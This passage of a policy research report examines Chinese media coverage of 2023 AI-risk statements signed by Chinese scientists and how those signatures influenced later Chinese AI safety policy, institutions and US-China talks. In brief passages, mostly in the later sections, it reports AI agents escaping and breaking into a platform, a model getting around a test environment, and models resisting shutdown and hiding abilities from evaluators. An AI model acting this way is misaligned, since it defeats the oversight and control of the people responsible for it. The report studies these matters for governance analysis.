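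By late June, Science and Technology Daily had quoted a Chinese expert, Huang Tiejun, in *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023), its article on the Beijing conference where Altman spoke. Huang argued at the conference that people can manage unpredictable AI, since they are unpredictable themselves and have long used ethics and laws to manage one another. The newspaper did not mention the Pause letter, which Huang had signed, according to Logogram.

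That report also covered rivalry between countries. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, thought global regulation would be hard while some Americans were hyping a Chinese threat. But Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, thought East and West both wanted AI's benefits without losing control of it.

### Coverage of Zeng at the UN

Several state outlets covered the Security Council meeting of 18 July. Xinhua's *UN envoy calls for AI balance of power* (2023) opened with Ambassador Zhang Jun, who had called AI a "double-edged sword". Minlu Zhang's *Chinese envoy calls for multilateralism in AI governance* (2023), in China Daily, also opened with him. The opening paragraphs are almost identical, so the two articles are to some extent the same report. State media usually put the country's ambassador first, so doing so here is not evidence that anyone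 wanted to hide Zeng.

According to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, the Global Times published Zeng's speech, including the passage on extinction, as an English opinion article on 19 July. Its news coverage seems to have differed. In a report that Village Voice News republished and credited to the Global Times, Zeng spoke about human control of weapons and the UN's leading role, but not about extinction. Other Chinese experts in the report warned of an AI arms race and praised China's regulations.

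If the credit is right, the newspaper printed the extinction warning under Zeng's own name but left it out of its news report. The meeting was about peace and security, so a reporter had good reason to focus on weapons. Still, to someone who read only the news report, Zeng's views would have seemed much closer to the Chinese government's.

### Ditchley, Bletchley and the October paper

Tsinghua AIR published the Ditchley statement in full, first in Chinese and then in English, and named all four signatories from China. Its list of notable signatories starts with Bengio, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang HongJiang and Zeng, and puts Russell, who had helped to convene the meeting, after them. The institute was clearly proud of the Chinese role, and its English notice of 6 November put "Dean Ya-Qin Zhang" at the start of the headline. The institute also kept the warning of existential risk (生存性风险). But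 a university website exists partly to promote the university, so the post is not evidence that newspaper editors found the statement interesting.

About five days later, in the Chinese edition of the Global Times, Cui and Chen (2023) asked whether the Bletchley Declaration could prevent a "mutiny" by AI (*首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止“智能叛变”?*). They interviewed Zeng, one of the four Ditchley signatories from China, who had attended the Bletchley summit by invitation. Zeng told them that the next summit would be better with 40 or more countries, and that only the UN was suitable for the most inclusive kind of AI governance. Cui and Chen identified Zeng as a member of the national AI governance committee but did not mention Ditchley or any of the statements he had signed that year.

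Cui and Chen also mistranslated the declaration's warning of "unintended issues of control" as 无意识控制, roughly "unconscious control". Yao Jia, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, then explained this as AI hallucination, in which a model produces false statements that people readily believe. So a major national newspaper described the declaration's second danger as chatbots making false statements, when it was AI systems that people fail to control.

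The article does discuss physical harm, citing an industrial robot that had killed a South Korean worker that week because it could not tell a person from a box of produce. Huang Xiaoqing, the founder of a Chinese robot company, responded that developers must make sure robots never harm people. This recognition failure is very different from the loss of control discussed in the October paper.

No Chinese-language news report from 2023 on the October paper is known. Sixth Tone, a state-owned English-language magazine in Shanghai, mentioned the paper's funding demand in January 2024 in *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future*. The article named Yao and Xue as supporters of spending a third of AI research funds on safety, but it dated the call to November, though the paper had come out on 24 October. It also explained existential risk and the double meaning of *anquan*, which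 few of the other items did.

Sixth Tone also reported that Zhang Ya-Qin had called in late November for 10 percent of capital to go to safety. Only about a month earlier, he had endorsed one third in two separate texts. He repeated the lower figure in Beijing in March 2024. Sixth Tone did not point out the discrepancy, and readers would not have known that Zhang had co-authored the October paper.

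Tsinghua University introduced its May 2024 translation of the *Science* article by naming Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue and giving their positions at Xue's institute, where Yao chairs the academic committee. As with the Ditchley statement, the Chinese readers most likely to see the text already followed Tsinghua.

### The items side by side

In the table, "not in the opening" means only that the first paragraphs contain no such name or warning.

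| Date | Item | Language | Subject | Chinese signatories named | Extinction mentioned | Main frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | China Daily | English | Pause letter | No | "Risks to human survival" | Case for regulation; commercial rivalry in the caption |
| 13 April | Gong | English | Pause letter | No | "Risks to human survival" | Case for regulation |
| May | Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance | English | Pause letter | No | "Threats to humanity" | Foreign alarm |
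| 12 May | Shen | Chinese | Pause letter | Zeng | Only through fiction | Case for regulation |
| 31 May | TechNode | English | Extinction statement | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhan, Zeng | Yes | Science news |
| 31 May | RTHK | English | Extinction statement | Not in the opening | Yes | Foreign alarm |
| 3 June | Bove | Chinese and English | Extinction statement | No | Yes | Foreign alarm |
| 4 June | Zeng's essay in the Global Times | English | Both spring texts | Zeng, as author | Yes, as existential risk | Case for regulation |
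| 29 June | Science and Technology Daily | English | Beijing conference | Huang, but not as a signatory | No, only loss of control | Case for regulation |
| 19 July | Zeng's speech in the Global Times | English | UN meeting | Zeng, as author | Yes | Case for regulation |
| July | Village Voice News | English | UN meeting | Zeng, but not as a signatory | No | Case for regulation |
| 19 July | Xinhua | English | UN meeting | Not in the opening | Not in the opening | Case for regulation |
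| 20 July | Zhang | English | UN meeting | Not in the opening | Not in the opening | Case for regulation |
| About 6 November | Tsinghua AIR | Chinese and English | Ditchley statement | Yao, both Zhangs, Zeng | Yes, as existential risk | Science news |
| 11 November | Cui and Chen | Chinese | Bletchley summit | Zeng, but not as a signatory | No | Case for regulation |
| 17 January 2024 | Sixth Tone | English | AI safety in China | Yao, Xue | Yes, as existential risk | Case for regulation |
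| 27 May 2024 | Tsinghua University | Chinese and English | *Science* version of the October paper | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue | Yes | Science news |

Three of the five items that include Chinese text come from news outlets. Only Shen named a Chinese signatory, and that article said little about extinction. Bove discussed extinction without naming a Chinese signatory, and Cui and Chen did neither. These articles suggest that someone who relied on Chinese-language news could easily have missed that Chinese scientists were warning of human extinction, but three articles are far too few to show that most people missed it.

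Chinese media most often presented the statements as a case for regulation. This suited the signatories, who wanted regulation; Beijing, which was already writing rules for generative AI; and state papers, which could present China as ahead of other countries. The coverage hardly mentions commercial rivalry outside the caption in China Daily. None of the items appears to accuse the Chinese signatories of helping foreigners hold China back, although it would have been easy to say this about the Pause letter.

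### What the missing coverage could mean

Chinese-language searches find no reports by Xinhua, 36Kr or the Shanghai news site The Paper on the Extinction statement. It is unclear whether People's Daily, the business magazine Caixin or the nationalist site Guancha covered it, or whether most mainland outlets covered the Ditchley statement.

The scarcity of search results isn't good evidence of censorship, because old Chinese web pages often disappear and general search engines index WeChat articles poorly. Chinese terms for the risk also vary. Tsinghua AIR used 生存性风险 for existential risk, while Fortune China used 灭绝 for extinction and 灭世 for the end of the world, so a search for one term can easily miss an article that uses another. Editors may also have decided that a one-sentence statement from a San Francisco non-profit wasn't worth much space.

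A leaked instruction to editors would be better evidence of censorship, as would an article that was online in June 2023 and disappeared soon afterwards while similar articles stayed up. No example of either is known. A complete ban on the subject is unlikely, because Fortune China printed "extinction risk" in Chinese and a state university published the whole Ditchley statement. The largest outlets may have quietly preferred other topics, but that would be hard to distinguish from a lack of interest.

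Later coverage readily named Chinese scientists. Fortune China (2024) included Yao among the three Turing Award winners behind the Venice statement and described him as the mentor of successful Chinese entrepreneurs. Coverage from June 2023 isn't quite comparable, because Yao was not a known signatory of the Extinction statement and its Chinese signatories were less famous. In July 2025, the Shanghai business outlet Yicai reported Yao's warning that AI might become hard to control alongside his praise for the city as a centre for AI safety governance, which made the story more positive. In May 2026, Tsinghua I-AIIG used the words "existential AI risks" in its own report on Xue and Zeng's visit to Washington, though again in English.

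## Did the 2023 signatures change anything in China?

Chinese officials moved closer to the signatories' concerns after 2023, and several signatories gained better platforms for raising them. The signatures probably contributed only a little to this. Some of the scientists had been advising the government for years before they signed, and a British summit, stronger Chinese models and American diplomacy all pushed in a similar direction. Binding rules changed less, and China is not known to have adopted the Ditchley statement's most distinctive demands.

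### The meetings after Ditchley

Yao, Zeng and the two Zhangs, the four Ditchley signatories from China, all signed again at the next two meetings, in Beijing in March 2024 and in Venice that September. According to the labels on the IDAIS website, 13 of the 25 signatories in Beijing worked in China, compared with four at Ditchley. Gao and Zhan are not on the website's list.

The nine newcomers gave the Chinese side much better connections. They included Xue and the former vice-minister Fu Ying, as well as people from companies, who had been absent at Ditchley. Zhang Peng ran Zhipu AI, a leading developer of language models, Li Hang was head of research at ByteDance, and Tian Tian ran RealAI. Two months after the Beijing meeting, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, which Singer and colleagues describe as a pledge to set risk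 thresholds that trigger safety measures. The meeting may have encouraged Zhipu to sign, but a company whose chief executive attends such meetings was already likely to do so.

Company participation was lower in Venice, where Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist and a Tsinghua professor, was the only signatory from a Chinese company. Most of the other new signatories from China worked at state-backed laboratories.

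On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. According to IDAIS, the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". This is the organisers' account and names no official, and the officials may simply have been polite to visiting Turing Award winners. The participants met senior officials again after the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, but IDAIS does not report how those officials reacted. There is good evidence that the scientists had access to officials, but very little about what the officials did as a result.

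Hinton, Yao, Xue and Fu all attended the Shanghai meeting. The website labels only Fu as a signatory of the Shanghai statement, but its list is almost certainly unfinished. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also took part in a fifth meeting, which produced the London Declaration of 2026.

### From unnamed red lines to an international body

The Ditchley signatories had demanded red lines without listing any, and the Beijing group proposed five. It wanted to prohibit developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks. Some of these behaviors were still mostly hypothetical in March 2024. By July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which seems to cross the line on cyberattacks.

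In Venice the signatories addressed how countries could trust each other to respect such limits. They called for international agreements on emergency preparedness, fuller safety guarantees for advanced systems, and research into ways to verify developers' and governments' claims. Without verification, a country that respects a red line cannot check whether its rival does too.

The Shanghai statement is more about AI that already exists. Its signatories wrote that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. They called for red lines that others can verify, supported by an international body that would coordinate standards. The Financial Times had mistakenly reported in 2023 that the Ditchley group wanted an international regulator, but two years later signatories in the same series were asking for something fairly close to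 one.

Outside IDAIS, four of the seven backed a prohibition on developing superintelligence, whereas the Ditchley statement had mostly set conditions on development. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the October 2025 statement calling for the prohibition, and Zeng told Bernie Sanders that he and Xue had supported it too. A year later, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). It is unclear whether any of the seven joined them.

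### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris, several of the same people launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. Singer and colleagues name Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu as notable figures in building it. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, hosted the launch.

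The British institute tests models, for instance to see whether they could help a novice launch a cyberattack, and it started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. But in June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA, and no sign that it would test models itself. Its phone number and address were Tsinghua's. Its website was only in English, though an organisation that wanted to influence Chinese developers would presumably have published something in Chinese.

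CnAISDA is a network of institutions, so the government did not have to choose one of them as the national institute, a role for which several had been competing. Some members, including BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, test models, although the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and later led a separate institute for the city of Beijing.

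CnAISDA's tie to the government is also unclear. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support", and Singer and colleagues find this credible, but nobody has said publicly which department gave the support. Singer and colleagues suggest it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency. One CnAISDA member, a research centre under the industry ministry, had little previous connection to AI safety and may be there to represent industry's interests.

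Even the name suggests a compromise. "Safety" comes before "development" in English, and the order is reversed in Chinese (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络).

The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris shows the influence of the dialogues more clearly than any government text. It calls for scientific consensus on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Such thresholds had been a session topic in Venice five months earlier. The Chinese version calls only for early warnings, not thresholds. Both versions say that the international community should be able to curb the "operation of dangerous models", which is a milder version of the Ditchley demand for shutdown.

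This overlap is to be expected, since Yao, Xue and Fu belonged to both groups. They had taken the ideas into an organisation with some official backing, which is a real change from 2023, when they had only their own names to put behind such proposals. But the overlap doesn't show that anyone in the government had accepted the ideas.

### Policy entrepreneurs

Singer and colleagues call Yao, Xue and Fu "policy entrepreneurs", people who spend their time and reputation on getting a government to adopt an idea. Their argument has roughly four steps:

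1. A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s.
2. In 2023 the Extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, both of which included prominent Chinese figures, made the worry respectable as a matter for policy.
3. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes at Bletchley. This gave the group a model to copy and a reason that officials could understand, since a country without an institute might be left out of the discussions between institutes.
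4. The group adapted the model to Chinese politics, with a network in place of a new agency and development in the name.

The third and fourth steps have the best support. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute after Max Tegmark raised it, and three months later Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations bearing almost the same name that CnAISDA took. The second step has weaker support. Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews but name no official who took the risk more seriously because of a signature. The Extinction statement and the summit also came only five months apart, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

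The idea that AI safety is a global public good spread from China to the West as well as from the West to China. The phrase was in the Ditchley statement in October 2023. Xue was the lead drafter of a July 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety the same way, and in September 2024 the idea became central to the Venice statement.

The English website and the launch in Paris fit Singer and colleagues' caveat that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to be represented in global discussions. The scientists may still have got what they wanted, because CnAISDA's members can use it for purposes other than the government's.

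The paper also calls for some caution because people involved in dialogues have some reason to find that they work. One co-author, Oliver Guest, had co-written the 2023 guide to AI safety dialogues with Fynn Heide, who helps run IDAIS. The president of the Carnegie Endowment, which published the paper, signed the Venice statement. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives a less favorable view, describing intense academic debate on AI governance with apparently limited influence on policymaking.

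### Official language from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024, at a meeting known as the Third Plenum, the Communist Party's Central Committee set the goal of establishing an AI *anquan* supervision system, which it placed beside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity. This grouping resembles the one in the Extinction statement, but the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". Only a Jiangsu official, writing later in the People's Daily, asked for research on "frontier safety technology".

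A more specific text, the first AI Safety Governance Framework, followed in September. A standards committee wrote it under the guidance of China's internet regulator. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the framework did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The Beijing group had included replication and power-seeking in its list of red lines six months earlier. The committee could have taken them from that list or from one of the many Western papers that discuss the same dangers. Self-awareness was not on the group's list, so the committee evidently had other sources as well.

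In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, held its first study session on AI since 2018, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues thought this language gave CnAISDA more credibility. They proposed watching the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July to see how seriously top leaders engaged with the subject.

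Xi attended the conference for the first time in July 2026 and said there that AI should "always remain under human control". This shows how prominent the subject had become, though a president has many reasons unrelated to extinction risk to attend his country's largest AI event.

The standards committee, TC260, updated the framework in September 2025 and again in September 2026. The second version added "preventing loss of control" as a principle. The third, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people should watch whether its development outruns their ability to predict and control it. It includes dangers to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展) among the risks that call for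 timely measures.

None of the main official texts of 2023 was this explicit, so the language has changed considerably. But TC260 also calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), which is hard to reconcile with the prohibition that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had signed a year earlier. It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off China's supply of chips, so the old complaint about American restrictions remains alongside the newer worry about control.

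### The Ditchley demands beside Chinese rules

The frameworks are guidance. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the second is not binding, though it may preview future standards. The third comes from the same committee. The table compares the Ditchley demands with the closest Chinese measures known by late 2026.

| Ditchley demand | Nearest Chinese measure | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of models above a capability threshold | Registration of generative AI offered to the public | Partial; depends on public use |
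| Monitoring of large data centres | None known for this purpose | None |
| Tracking of AI incidents | Politburo's call for emergency response; planned incident channel with the United States | Partial |
| Independent audits of frontier developers | Outside assessments that developers may commission | Partial; optional |
| Predictions of a model's behaviour | None known | None |
| Red lines and shutdown of all copies | Guidelines on blocking improper behaviour by AI agents | Weak |
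| Proof of safety to regulators | Security review before public release | Partial; mostly about content |
| One third of AI research and development on safety | None known | None |
| International coordination process | Talks with Washington; proposed World AI Cooperation Organization | Partial |

Two of the better matches, registration and the security review, are older than the Ditchley statement, so it can't have caused them. The newest relevant rules are the May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to The Straits Times, they require developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and they leave the final decision to the user. This would help stop one misbehaving agent, but it would not remove every copy of a dangerous model, especially copies in other countries.

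The spread of Chinese open-weight models has made that demand even harder to meet than in 2023. TC260 acknowledges that nobody can update or repair every copy of an open-source model. In August 2026, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

Evaluation criteria have changed less than the official language. A report by CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry and a member of CnAISDA, found that Chinese evaluations focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, according to AI Safety in China. In May 2026 Concordia AI found through its own monitoring that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated, so there is little sign that the signatures made models safer in that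 respect.

A comprehensive AI law might eventually close some of these gaps. In August 2026 a Foreign Ministry official said that China was accelerating research into one, which is little progress from the cabinet's position three years earlier. According to AI Safety in China, Zhang Linghan, who led work on an unofficial draft, argued in two newspaper essays that the approach was evolving and had not stalled, since China could add AI provisions to existing laws. The new AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law is some evidence for this. An expert draft from 2025 also added protection for whistleblowers, a demand in the October paper that the Chinese translation at Xue's school had left out, but expert drafts do not commit the government to anything.

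### Talks between Beijing and Washington

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, between the Beijing and Venice meetings. The talks went badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. China's choice of delegation suggests that the scientists had not yet persuaded Beijing that extreme risks were urgent.

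After Donald Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed on an intergovernmental AI dialogue. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* described this as the promised end of a two-year freeze. There is no evidence that the agreement was connected to Xue and Zeng's appearance on Capitol Hill about two weeks before the visit, and Sanders, who invited them, was an unlikely intermediary with Trump.

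China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold the next round of the dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

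An October commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives some idea of what Beijing wanted from the November round. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggested that China and the US define which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents each must report and how quickly. The Ditchley signatories had called on governments to track incidents but had not defined them, so this would be progress on one of their vaguer demands. The people the account consulted included a core participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, so such ideas could plausibly have come from those talks.

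On 10 or 11 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that work on a new round of AI talks had begun and that each side could use the direct channels to warn the other of serious incidents, according to a Russian state news report, Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Zeng had asked the Security Council for human control of nuclear weapons in 2023, but so had many others.

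It is unclear whether the November round took place. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece published on 24 November on the website of the business magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The Ditchley signatories had asked for this three years earlier, and the governments apparently still had not discussed it.

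### What else could explain the change?

Chinese officials may already have had the idea before the 2023 statements. The phrase about human control that Xi used in July 2026 goes back at least to the 2021 document from Xue's committee. If the scientists influenced that wording, they did so as advisers, two years before any of them signed a statement.

The Bletchley summit probably affected Chinese institutions more than the signatures did, because a government invited to a summit has to choose a delegation and a position, while academics' signatures do not require it to do anything. The British and American AI safety institutes then gave China something to match. The signatures may still have helped indirectly, by showing foreign organisers whom to invite and by giving the scientists a reputation abroad that was useful at home.

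American diplomacy is another possible cause. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former Biden administration official recalled that Beijing at first gave the subject a "cold shoulder" because it resented export controls. The official said Beijing changed its approach after realising that the world expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside. This is one side's account, and the official has an obvious interest in believing that the pressure worked, but it explains the timing of official talks better than the scientists' statements do.

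Stronger Chinese models had mixed effects. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's leaders gained confidence after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and they encouraged faster deployment and promised better AI laws. Success made AI more valuable to the economy, which is a reason to regulate it lightly. It also meant that a dangerous model could come from China as easily as from the United States. Singer and colleagues think that leaders may worry more about risks that arise at home.

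By 2026 there was also direct evidence of AI misbehaving, so officials no longer had to rely on scientists' predictions. TC260 cites industry reports for its examples of models that resist shutdown. Beijing had a more traditional security concern too. In September the minister of state security warned that the most capable models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI could threaten critical Chinese infrastructure. These developments would probably have produced much of the third framework even if nobody in China had signed anything in 2023.

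Some sceptics doubt that there was any change of mind. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argued that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith and that Washington should keep up maximum pressure through export controls. The Geneva talks are decent evidence for this view, as is the inclusion of export controls in TC260's list of risks. The guidelines on agents fit it less well, because they place demands on China's own developers without gaining Beijing anything from Washington.

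Beijing has not come to support slowing AI development either. The Global Times's English edition printed Zeng's defence of the Pause letter in 2023, but in September 2026 the newspaper attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic.

Without the 2023 signatures, the frameworks and the talks with Washington would probably look much the same. The dialogues and CnAISDA are the most likely to have been different. Western scientists would have had a harder time finding partners for a meeting in Beijing, and China might have set up its safety institute later, or under people less worried about extinction.
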